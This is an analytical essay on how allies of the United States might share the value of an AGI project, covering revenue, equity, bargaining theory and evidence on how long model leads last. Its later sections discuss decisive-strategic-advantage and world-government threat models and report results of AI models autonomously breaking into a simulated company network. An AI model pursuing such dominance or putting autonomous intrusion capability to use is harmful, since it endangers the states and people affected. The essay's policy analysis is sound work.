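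Revenue needs a definition too, though the choice affects the ally's payment less. Anthropic sells some of its work through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which keep a cut. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts everything the customers pay as revenue and treats the cut as a marketing cost. If half of the sales in the worked example went through cloud companies that kept 20%, revenue after the cut would be $180 billion, and the ally's 5% would be $9 billion instead of $10 billion.

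### How a host could shrink the base

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong incentive to look profitable. A host that owed its allies part of the profit would have an incentive to look less profitable. Each row below changes one thing in the worked example.

| Change | 5% of sales | 5% of profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| The project spends $20 billion more on training | $10 billion | nothing |
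| American suppliers raise their prices by a ninth | $10 billion | nothing |
| The host's agencies take a quarter of the output for free | $7.5 billion | nothing |
| The project sells everything at half price to an American reseller | $5 billion | nothing |

Reinvestment, the first change, may be sensible. If better models bring in more customers, a project could be right to put all its profit into training for ten years. An ally that owned part of the project would then hold a more valuable asset, whereas one with only a yearly share of profit would have received nothing. The sums can be enormous. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals around 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

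The suppliers and the reseller are examples of transfer pricing, the setting of prices between businesses with the same owner or the same interests. It can move profit from one business to another without anyone breaking a contract. Tax authorities usually check such prices by asking what unrelated companies would have charged, but if the project were the only seller of AGI, they would have no comparable sales to check against.

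Such disputes last for years even over ordinary software. Microsoft told investors that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed adjustments in September 2023 to its taxes for 2004 to 2013, mainly over transactions between the company's own units. In March 2026, the IRS was still auditing 2014 to 2017. An ally checking the books of a foreign government's project would have fewer powers than a tax authority has over a domestic company.

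Allies would find free use by the host's government the most awkward to challenge, because they would support some of its purposes, such as testing the model for safety or defending shared networks. The agreement could count every token the host uses as a sale at the average price other customers pay. For sales through a reseller, it could use the reseller's final price instead of the project's. Both rules would keep the sales base at $200 billion, but the host would have to pay the difference out of its budget.

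### Equity in Forethought's plan

Equity is part ownership, which entitles the holder to a share of the project's profits and value. Forethought's plan divides the equity in an international project in advance. The United States gets 52%, and the eight other founders get 15% between them. Another 10% is for all countries in good standing, meaning those that don't attack the members or train very powerful models without permission. The project sells the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals to raise money for successive training runs.

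If the project paid out all of the worked example's $20 billion annual profit, the United States would receive $10.4 billion a year and the other founders an average of $375 million each. A 5% stake would be unusually large for an ally in this plan. A non-founder such as France could buy a stake of that size from the 23%.

Forethought splits the reserved tenth in half, dividing one half equally among countries and the other by population. The first half would give each of some 190 countries about $5 million a year, and the second would provide about 12 cents per person. Forethought wants non-members to gain from the project so they have less reason to steal the model or race against it, but 12 cents per person won't persuade anyone. If the project made $10 trillion a year, the half divided by population would provide about $60 per person, which would be a serious sum in the poorest countries.

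If countries receive the reserved tenth of the equity without investing, the holders of the other 90% have to provide all the capital. An ally with 5% of the equity would then pay about 5.6% of the cost.

The draft treaty also makes these terms interim. The members would agree on final terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. They would therefore be renegotiating their shares when those were most valuable, and the host would probably need its allies least at that point.

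### How Intelsat matched ownership to use

Forethought's precedent, Intelsat, went through a renegotiation of this kind, and the allies gained from it. The Americans wanted a quick deal when they signed the first agreements in 1964 and, as *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* recounts, promised to negotiate permanent terms later. But Europe, Canada and Japan were still useful to them in 1973, since an international telephone satellite is only useful if people in other countries are connected to it.

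Intelsat's members put in capital, paid for the satellite capacity they used and received a return on their capital. Investment shares followed use, so a country that accounted for 5% of the traffic also owned about 5% of the system. This has a useful effect on disputes over prices. Suppose the members are the AGI project's only customers, and the ally uses 5% of the output and owns 5% of the equity:

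- At current prices, it pays $10 billion for its use and receives $1 billion of the profit, so its net cost is $9 billion.
- If the project doubles its prices and everyone uses as much as before, the ally pays $20 billion. The profit rises to $220 billion, of which the ally receives $11 billion. Its net cost is again $9 billion.

An ally that both owns and uses 5% of the project always ends up paying 5% of its $180 billion costs, so it has no reason to care what the host charges. If it used 5% but owned only 2%, the price rise would leave it $6 billion a year worse off. This works only if the project pays out its profits and the host pays for its own use like everyone else.

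Intelsat's members received technical information and a return on their capital, and could also win contracts in proportion to their investment if their price and quality were competitive. An AGI project could award contracts on the same terms for Dutch chip-making machines or Japanese materials, and those countries would earn from the project whether or not it made a profit.

### Shares on the stock market

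An older proposal, the windfall clause, would leave ownership unchanged. In 2020, researchers at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI suggested that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those ever became enormous. Their example threshold was 1% of the world's economic output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year, so the project in the worked example would owe nothing.

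AI companies have since moved towards more ordinary forms of ownership. OpenAI had limited how much its investors could earn, but in October 2025 it reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared public purpose. Its employees, investors and a charitable foundation own it. Anthropic offered shares to the public in November 2026 (Anthropic 2026).

Bostrom wants companies like these to develop AGI and sell shares to people all over the world, a model he calls open global investment. Foreign governments could buy in too, including rivals of the United States, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Different classes of share could carry different numbers of votes, so a government could receive a large share of the profit without gaining much control. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom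 thinks these promises would be more reliable than a new treaty, because property law is old and well tested, and because powerful people in many countries would lose money if the host broke them.

He also argues that open investment would be fairer than a purely American project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. An American project shared equally among all Americans would score 0.96, since 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it. He estimates that worldwide share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. The arithmetic is right, but an allied government would care more about how much of the company its own country held. The Gini coefficient could be 0.91 even if people in Portugal, for example, owned almost none of the company.

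At the $83 share price in Anthropic's IPO, the company was worth $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so a 5% stake would have cost $75 billion. The whole offering of 980 million shares came to about $81 billion, so a government would have had to buy nearly all of it to get 5%. At the third-quarter rate, the government's share of adjusted operating profit would be $500 million a year, or 0.7% of what it had paid.

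The price is so high because investors already expect Anthropic to grow enormously. A government that buys at that price does well only if AI earns even more than investors expect. A founding member of an AGI project pays only what the chips and buildings cost, with no premium for expected growth, though it could lose everything it put in if the project fails.

The American government would have a say in a purchase that large. Bostrom notes that its committee for reviewing foreign investment can block even a significant minority stake, or limit the buyer's votes and access to information.

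### What Microsoft gets from OpenAI

Microsoft has been a partner of OpenAI since 2019, and their contract is the closest existing equivalent to an ally's share in an AGI project. Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026) set out two versions of the terms, six months apart. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* has the same text as Microsoft (2026).

| Entitlement | October 2025 | April 2026 |
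|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built AGI | Through 2030, whatever OpenAI builds, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Equity | About 27%, worth about $135 billion | Still a major shareholder |

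The companies don't disclose the cap or the percentage. Quartz (2026) cites a source who told the broadcaster CNBC that the percentage was 20.

OpenAI's 2025 results show how differently a share of revenue and a share of equity can turn out. The company had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to capefearadvisors's *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which summarises accounts obtained by the writer Ed Zitron. If the 20% applied to all revenue, Microsoft was owed about $2.6 billion for the year. A 27% share of the operating loss would be about $5.6 billion. A shareholder doesn't have to cover a company's losses, but those losses can reduce the shareholder's own reported earnings. PYMNTS's *Microsoft's AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code* reports that the investment cost Microsoft $3.1 billion in one quarter.

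The equity was still the better investment on paper. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that its stake was worth roughly ten times what it had put in. But a government that has to pay benefits every month can't easily spend a paper gain, and would probably prefer the revenue.

Microsoft also earns money as OpenAI's supplier. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, mostly for computing. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) puts Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A supplier gets its money before anyone works out the profit. An ally that provided electricity or data centres could be paid in the same way, but most of the project's suppliers would probably be American.

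Several of the contract's details would matter to an ally:

- Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's latest funding rounds, in which new investors bought shares and everyone else's percentage fell. The same dilution would reduce an ally's 5% to about 4.2%. A right to buy part of each new issue would prevent this, if the ally could afford to use it.

- The revenue share also covers OpenAI's deals with other cloud companies, as Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement before the April revision. That would prevent a host from routing its sales through a reseller that the agreement didn't mention.

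- Under the October terms, the revenue share would have ended once the panel verified AGI. For an ally in an AGI project, that is about when the payments should begin.

- The cap that replaced this condition could be nearly as bad. Suppose the ally's payments had a total cap of $40 billion. At $10 billion a year, they would last four years. If AGI made sales ten times as large, they would stop after about five months.

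### If the host won't sell

Money is useful to an ally only if someone will sell it what it needs. During the American ban of June 2026, a foreign government could not have bought access to Fable 5 at any price. Bostrom accepts that a host might restrict sales of advanced AI, both abroad and to its own citizens. He answers that foreign shareholders would at least get part of the economic gains, which they wouldn't if the project were purely American. That is true, but an ally that needed the model to protect its power grid would still lack that protection, even if it had money to repair the grid after an attack.

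Microsoft evidently didn't think money was enough, since its licence lasts two years longer than its revenue share and covers models built after AGI. But under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research, which includes models meant only for internal use, end in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. OpenAI could then withhold what an ally would most want, its strongest model, even from a partner that owned more than a quarter of the company.

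The case for money is much stronger if AGI turns out to be mainly an economic change. Forethought says American political leaders might expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, or they might take seriously the possibility that it will improve so quickly that the economy begins to double every year. Forethought thinks they are more likely to hold something like the first view, though they could be wrong. If AI is like electricity, several companies would probably sell similar models, and an ally could buy most of what it needed. Its main problem would be lost wages and taxes, which money would replace directly. The payments would also grow with these losses, because the project would sell most when it was replacing the most workers.

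This works as insurance only if the share is calculated on the right base. Competition could push prices down until the project made no profit, even as its customers went on replacing staff. An ally with 5% of the profit would then receive nothing in the years it needed the money most. Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, a sign that such pressure already exists. An uncapped percentage of sales would still pay out in those years. The ally could also ask for the higher of 0.5% of sales or 5% of profit, in case the project became extremely profitable.

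If growth were explosive, even a tiny share could be plenty. An ally with 0.1% of a $10 trillion annual profit would get $10 billion, the same as 5% of sales in the worked example. Bostrom makes a similar point about far larger fortunes, but adds that some of what people and states want depends on having more than others, and no fixed sum can satisfy those wants.

An agreement could also give the ally a right to buy chips or access to models. In Forethought's draft treaty, members may buy the most advanced chips, and other countries in good standing may pay to use the models that the project opens. Because the project decides which models to open, an ally would be better protected if it could choose each year between cash and tokens at the average price. It could then insist on tokens whenever the project was turning customers away.

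## The case that the value cannot be divided

An ally could win every clause it asked for, including the right to insist on tokens, and still miss most of AGI's value if that value lay mainly in control over what comes next. The leading state could use AGI to build better AI, use the better AI to disarm its rivals, and then set the terms on which everyone else lived. The ally would still receive 5% of the tokens, but having them would not change anything important.

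In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage. A state, company or AI system has one if its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the underlying idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a better one until people were far behind.

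Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, applies the idea to American allies. If the best systems become powerful enough to threaten a state's monopoly on violence, a country either owns one or is at the mercy of those who do. Leicht thinks nobody contests this logic, only its premises, which he doubts himself. He also worries that Europeans could get better products and cheaper goods and still be unable to refuse if Washington demanded land, resources or a military base, and he finds it hard to call such countries sovereign.

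### From a lead to control

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that Forethought published as work in progress, argues that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. The argument has five steps, and evidence could settle only some of them.

1. *Whoever runs the project decides what its AI does.* Somebody has to write the rules that the AI follows and settle the cases they don't cover. Forethought expects the project's governing board to do this. The founders can choose a different arrangement in the treaty, so this step is mostly a matter of institutional design, though it assumes that engineers can make an AI follow rules at all.

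2. *AGI speeds up AI research.* This is an empirical claim. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate by Eth and Davidson that automated research would make AI software improve three to six times as fast. The computing needed for a given result would then halve every one or two months instead of about every six.

3. *The lead grows instead of fading.* This is empirical too. Rivals can copy, steal or invest more. Forethought thinks the outcome depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts, and how much the project can do without outside help.

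4. *A large lead in AI gives power over other states.* In principle this is also empirical, but nobody can test it in advance. Forethought suggests that the leader might automate more than 99% of its economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building comparable AI. It calls these examples speculative.

5. *The leader keeps that power.* It could instead publish the model or give the weights to other governments, but it would be free not to. This is a prediction about what people would choose.

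If all five steps hold, it follows that an ally's share is worth whatever the leader allows. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a 17% chance. At 90% per step, the chance is 59%. Modest doubts about each step add up to serious doubt about the conclusion, but even a 17% chance of a world government is enough to worry an ally.

Sytsma's model shows that the chain doesn't strictly need the second step. In the model, two blocs compete, and one starts ahead both in technology and in how widely it uses AI. Each lead fades as the follower learns and adopts AI. But the two leads also reinforce each other, because better AI gets used more and developers learn from that use. If hardware is plentiful, the gap grows when the product of the two feedback rates exceeds the product of the two rates of fading.

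Suppose the lead in technology fades by 15% a year, which is Sytsma's central estimate, and the lead in use fades by 20%. The product of these rates is 0.03. If the feedback rates are 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.02, which is below 0.03, so the follower catches up. If the first feedback rate is 0.3 instead, the product is 0.06 and the gap keeps widening, even though AI has not sped up AI research by itself. Nobody has measured these feedback rates for AGI. Sytsma found no precedent for them and tried values from 0 to 1, so the model shows how a lead could become permanent but not how likely that is.

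The closest precedent for the last two steps is the atomic bomb. For several years after 1945, only the United States had usable atomic weapons. Pimpale recounts that some senior officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up, but the idea never went further than a strategy exercise. Eisenhower was appalled by the number of people such a war would kill. Drawing on Bostrom, Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* adds the explanation that people are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.

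The history of the atomic bomb is some evidence that a democracy with an overwhelming weapon may hold back. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a leader that could disarm others without bloodshed, as Forethought imagines, would not have Eisenhower's reason to hold back and would risk little by acting.

### A share and a prize

A simple model shows how much depends on the size of the prize for controlling the lead. An ally's yearly benefit has two parts. One is *s* × *G*, its share of the project's output multiplied by what that output is worth. The other is the prize, *P*, which goes entirely to whoever controls the lead.

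In the worked example, the project sells $200 billion of output a year. The table compares a prize worth $20 billion a year with one worth $20 trillion, which is less than a fifth of what the world economy now produces.

| | Small prize | Large prize |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the output | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Value of the prize | $20 billion | $20 trillion |
| Ally's benefit with a 5% share | $10 billion | $10 billion |
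| Ally's part of all the value, with a 5% share | 4.5% | 0.05% |
| Ally's part of all the value, with a 10% share | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of winning the prize that is worth as much as a 5% share | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

The ally gets the same $10 billion in both cases, but how that compares with everything else it might have sought is different. The ally should negotiate hard over its percentage if the prize is small, since almost all the value is then in the output. If the prize is large, even doubling the share leaves the ally with a thousandth of the total.

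In the second case, raising the probability of controlling the lead by one percentage point would be worth $200 billion a year, 20 times as much as the whole share. At that rate, a coalition of allies could justify spending $500 billion on Leicht's project to build their own model, even if the project had only a 1% chance of taking the lead. An ally that stayed in the American project would gain more by asking for votes on its decisions than by asking for tokens.

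The leader could also use AGI against the ally. If the leader used it to extract trade concessions that cost the ally $15 billion a year, the ally would be $5 billion a year worse off than if nobody had built AGI, even if it received its full share.

### Why the winner might not pay

A leader that wins a very large prize can still share it. If it gained $20 trillion a year, it could pay 20 allies $100 billion each and keep $18 trillion. Political scientists have studied this kind of settlement for decades to understand why states fight over things they could have divided.

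Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states bargaining over $100. Each can go to war at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning all of it. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If the prize can't be split, there may be no such deal. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold and over which France and Prussia went to war in 1870.

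But Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars. States can usually compensate the loser with money or a concession on another issue. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done with construction contracts. In principle, the two candidates for the Spanish throne could have alternated. When such deals fail, Fearon thinks the cause is usually something other than indivisibility, often domestic politics. By this reasoning, allies could accept American control of AGI in return for enough money, medicine or military protection.

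Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that there can be a deal both sides prefer to war even when the prize can't be divided. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 40% of the prize to each side on average, while tossing a coin for it is worth 50%. For Powell, the real obstacle is that states can't bind themselves to accept the result, so the loser may fight anyway. He compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

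This problem becomes severe when power shifts quickly, as people expect it to with AGI. The host needs its allies most before it has AGI, but most of what it promises them comes later. Powell was writing about war, and no ally would attack the United States over tokens, but the same logic applies if the ally's alternative is to walk away.

Suppose that the host and one ally can together produce $100 billion of value before AGI arrives and $900 billion afterwards.

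- If they fall out now, the host can still get $600 billion in total by itself, and the ally can get $150 billion, perhaps by selling its equipment elsewhere. That wastes $250 billion, so both would prefer a deal that gave the ally $200 billion and the host $800 billion.
- Once the host has AGI, it can get $880 billion of the remaining $900 billion without the ally. It will not settle for less, so nobody should believe a promise to pay the ally more than $20 billion at that point.
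- The most the host can credibly offer is therefore the whole $100 billion now and $20 billion later. The ally can get $30 billion more by walking away.

In Powell's analysis, a deal breaks down when one side's power grows by more than cooperation saves. Here, AGI raises what the host can get alone by $280 billion, from $600 billion to $880 billion, while cooperation saves only $250 billion. If AGI raised what the host can get alone to only $840 billion, the host could credibly offer the ally $160 billion, and the ally would stay. The deal would also survive if the host borrowed $50 billion and paid the ally in advance, or if something bound the host to make its later payments.

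The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If power shifts in small steps, they never fight, because the weaker side gives up a little more each time. In Powell's version, when fighting would destroy a fifth of the value, bargaining can break down only if the stronger side's chance of winning jumps by at least 25 percentage points.

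If AGI arrived gradually, a rupture between host and ally would therefore be less likely, but the ally's share would not be protected, because the weaker side in this model never gets more than it could have got by fighting. The ally could renegotiate every two years and stay on good terms with the host, and its share could still shrink from 5% to 1%.

The United States faced a version of the commitment problem in 1946, when it proposed to put atomic energy under international control. According to Dialogue Review, the plan collapsed when Stalin realised that the American side could easily outvote the Soviet Union on the Security Council. The two powers could have divided control of the bomb on paper, but the Soviet Union, as the weaker power, had no reason to trust the agreement.

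The leader could share the gains from AGI, and both sides might prefer that to a breakdown, so the claim that the value itself cannot be divided is too strong. It is much more plausible that states cannot credibly promise to divide it. Bostrom's plan to sell shares in an AGI company around the world faces the same difficulty, because it works only while the host country respects foreigners' property.

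Forethought thinks other countries could force a leader to share, and perhaps gain access to the weights, by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. It thinks this would be less likely to work against a group of countries that included the whole chip supply chain. An ally that makes such parts might therefore weaken its bargaining position by joining the group, unless it kept control over who could buy the parts.

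### Ordinary output and close rivals

The two-part model assumes that the prize is separate from the output and possibly far larger. But much of what AGI would do is work that people do now, such as treating patients, designing bridges and keeping accounts. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) predicts that people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes rather than military or scientific ones. A cancer drug works just as well in Osaka even if patients in Ohio got it first. If most of the value is of this kind, an ally with 5% of the output has close to 5% of the value.

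This is a good reply to the idea that tokens would be worthless, but ordinary output can also increase the leader's advantage. A million American agents doing accounts might not threaten anyone, but their earnings could pay for the next data centre. In one version of Sytsma's model, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from using it. Its lead can then grow even while the technology spreads to the follower.

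The prize would also be smaller if several developers stayed close together. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened a discussion of Bostrom's book in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that a team with a billion-dollar budget would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. He thought a decisive advantage would require a very fast change in ability, especially one that surprised the world. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Pimpale similarly considers a decisive advantage less likely if progress takes months or years, because several projects would be advancing at once.

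*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarises the sceptics' position before disputing it. The sceptics expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread across many projects and technology passing between them through trade and theft. They also expect coalitions to form against anyone who pulls ahead. Kokotajlo argued that a leader could still win under these conditions, but within months he decided that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the flaw and offers an improved version of the argument. The question is therefore still open, and the measured gaps between developers are better evidence on it than either side's intuitions.

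The sceptics' reply is weaker for a US-led project than for a start-up, partly because the United States begins with about 26% of the world's output, according to figures that Bostrom cites. If AGI tripled American output and left everyone else's unchanged, the American share would rise to 51%, and a tenfold increase would take it to 78%. Christiano's small team would need a far larger increase to reach those shares.

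The project might also remove the rivals that the sceptics are counting on. In one of Bostrom's versions, a single AGI company buys its competitors, and friendly governments hinder the rest, for example by restricting their access to advanced chips. An ally that joined such a project would help create the lead that threatened the value of its share.

### Richer and weaker at the same time

A country can gain a great deal from AGI in absolute terms and still lose ground relative to others. Suppose an ally's economy doubles from $2 trillion to $4 trillion, while the American economy grows fivefold, from $30 trillion to $150 trillion. The ally's people are on average twice as rich, but the American economy has gone from 15 times the size of theirs to 37.5 times.

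An ally's welfare depends mostly on how much it receives, rather than on how much the United States has. A hospital with twice the budget can treat more patients, however much American hospitals have. Relative wealth matters more for things in fixed supply. If Americans became five times as rich, they could outbid people in Lisbon for homes there, even if Portuguese incomes had doubled.

Security depends much more on rank. If both countries spend 3% of their output on defence, the ally's budget rises from $60 billion to $120 billion and the American budget from $900 billion to $4.5 trillion. The ally's forces are better than before but less able to resist American pressure. Leicht fears this situation, and a larger share of the tokens would do little about it unless that share also let the ally keep up with the United States.

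However, rank matters mainly against countries that might use force or pressure, and for most allies the United States isn't the country most likely to do so. Suppose a hostile power outside the project grows from $20 trillion to $30 trillion, and its economy goes from ten times the size of the ally's to 7.5 times. The ally has gained on its enemy, even though it has fallen behind its host. Japan might reasonably count that as an improvement in its security, as long as it trusted Washington more than Beijing.

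Security also doesn't always require being first. Britain and France deter much larger powers with a few nuclear submarines, because an attacker can't be sure of destroying them all. They need a certain number of weapons that would survive an attack, not a larger arsenal than the attacker's. Pimpale points out that a leader would have to defeat this retaliation before its advantage was decisive, for example by finding the submarines or shooting down their missiles. An ally with such weapons could fall a long way behind in AI and still be dangerous to attack, though it couldn't threaten nuclear war to get its tokens back.

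## Whether value comes from quantity or from being ahead

In the two-part model, how much an ally should care about its percentage depends on how large the prize for leading is compared with the value of the output. Nobody can measure that for AGI yet, but today's models offer some clues. If value comes from being ahead, leads should last long enough to be useful and grow over time, and the newest model should do things that no amount of an older one can. If value comes from quantity, rivals should catch up quickly, and an ally with an older model should be able to make up the difference by running more of it.

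### How long leads last

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress.

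The lead lasted about a week. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was already testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November, the day after Anthropic's launch (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). So OpenAI hadn't done four months of work in eight days. The two companies had probably been level for some time, and Anthropic published first.

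The index is also too imprecise to measure such small gaps reliably. For the early reasoning models, Epoch AI gives 90% intervals about three to five points wide, nearly as large as the lead.

Allies have more reason to watch the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, because an open-weight model is what they could run if the host gave them nothing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap shrinks when a new open model comes out and then widens by a day every day, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November.

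Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

The true gap may be longer, because developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones, but eight to ten on those with secret questions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, which is also longer than the average.

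Whether three months is a long time depends on the job. If testing a new drug takes six years, a country that gets the drug candidate 93 days late waits about 4% longer for a tested drug. Even a short delay could lose it the patent, though, since patents go to whoever files first. In AISI's latest test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to break into a company network. At that rate, a single copy working around the clock could break into about 145 such networks in 93 days. A three-month lead is therefore worth little in medicine, apart from patents, but potentially a great deal in cybersecurity, and it becomes more valuable as models work faster.

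### Models that aren't on sale

Public scores probably understate how far ahead the leading companies are. Raschka notes that these companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Unreleased models found the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November a research system running on another unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing.

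Safeguards also hide some of a model's ability. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public but kept Mythos 5.2, its less restricted counterpart, for vetted groups. Testing firms generally score the public model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5, it handed about 8% of the tasks to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score therefore partly reflected Opus's ability.

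Suppose the host uses each new model privately for 60 days before releasing it. An ally that relies on open-weight models is then 153 days behind the host instead of 93. An ally that buys the best public model is 60 days behind, although every published comparison would show no gap. The delay matters less for the race between Anthropic and OpenAI, since both have unreleased models, than for anyone who has to wait for the release.

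### A network only the newer models could break into

A short lead could still matter a great deal if the newest model can do something important that its predecessor can't. The best evidence that this happens comes from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range (a simulated network in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack by itself). It imitates the computer systems of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contains no deliberate weakness for models to find, and security experts reviewed its design.

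The AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on it and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin gives the median times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

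OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so within about four months the company went from a model that never succeeded to one that always did.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search, but there were also fewer ways in, and the models had no internet access. These conditions are a good reason to doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra could do the same to a real company with a good security team, but less of a reason to doubt the difference between model generations.

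The difference looks smaller on short tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in both. Small differences can become large in a long attack, because one failure may be enough to stop it. If an attack has 32 steps, a model that gets each step right 94% of the time will complete 14% of its attempts, while one that does so 99% of the time will complete 72%. Real models can retry a step, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows how steady improvement can look like a sudden jump.

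Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection (52% against 51%), and it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI regards Zero Energy as hardened, so the two evaluators evidently define the term differently. The newer model's advantage might be much smaller against a network with alert defenders.

More than one company can also make a similar jump. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Within months Claude Fable 5 reached 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. AISI hasn't yet published results for other companies' models on Zero Energy, so nobody outside those companies knows whether OpenAI had a lead there or for how long.

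### Replacing a better model with more attempts

An ally with a large quota of GPT-5.6 Sol could run it on the same network thousands of times. That would help if Sol has even a small chance of success on each attempt, but not if it has none. The table shows how many independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success, and what they would cost in total if each attempt cost $168, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

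| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | about $1,500 |
| 5% | 59 | about $9,900 |
| 1% | 299 | about $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about $500,000 |
| 0% | No number is enough | |

The ally in the worked example has a quota worth $10 billion a year. It could afford 299 attempts on the control systems of every power station it has, and 2,995 on the most important ones. So if Sol succeeded once in 100 attempts, quantity could replace quality for the most important systems, but hardly for those of every small business, such as a dentist's office.

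AISI's result doesn't settle which row applies. If Sol had 12 attempts, as the newer models did, 12 failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. That is a serious possibility, since OpenAI found that changing two settings tripled its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games.

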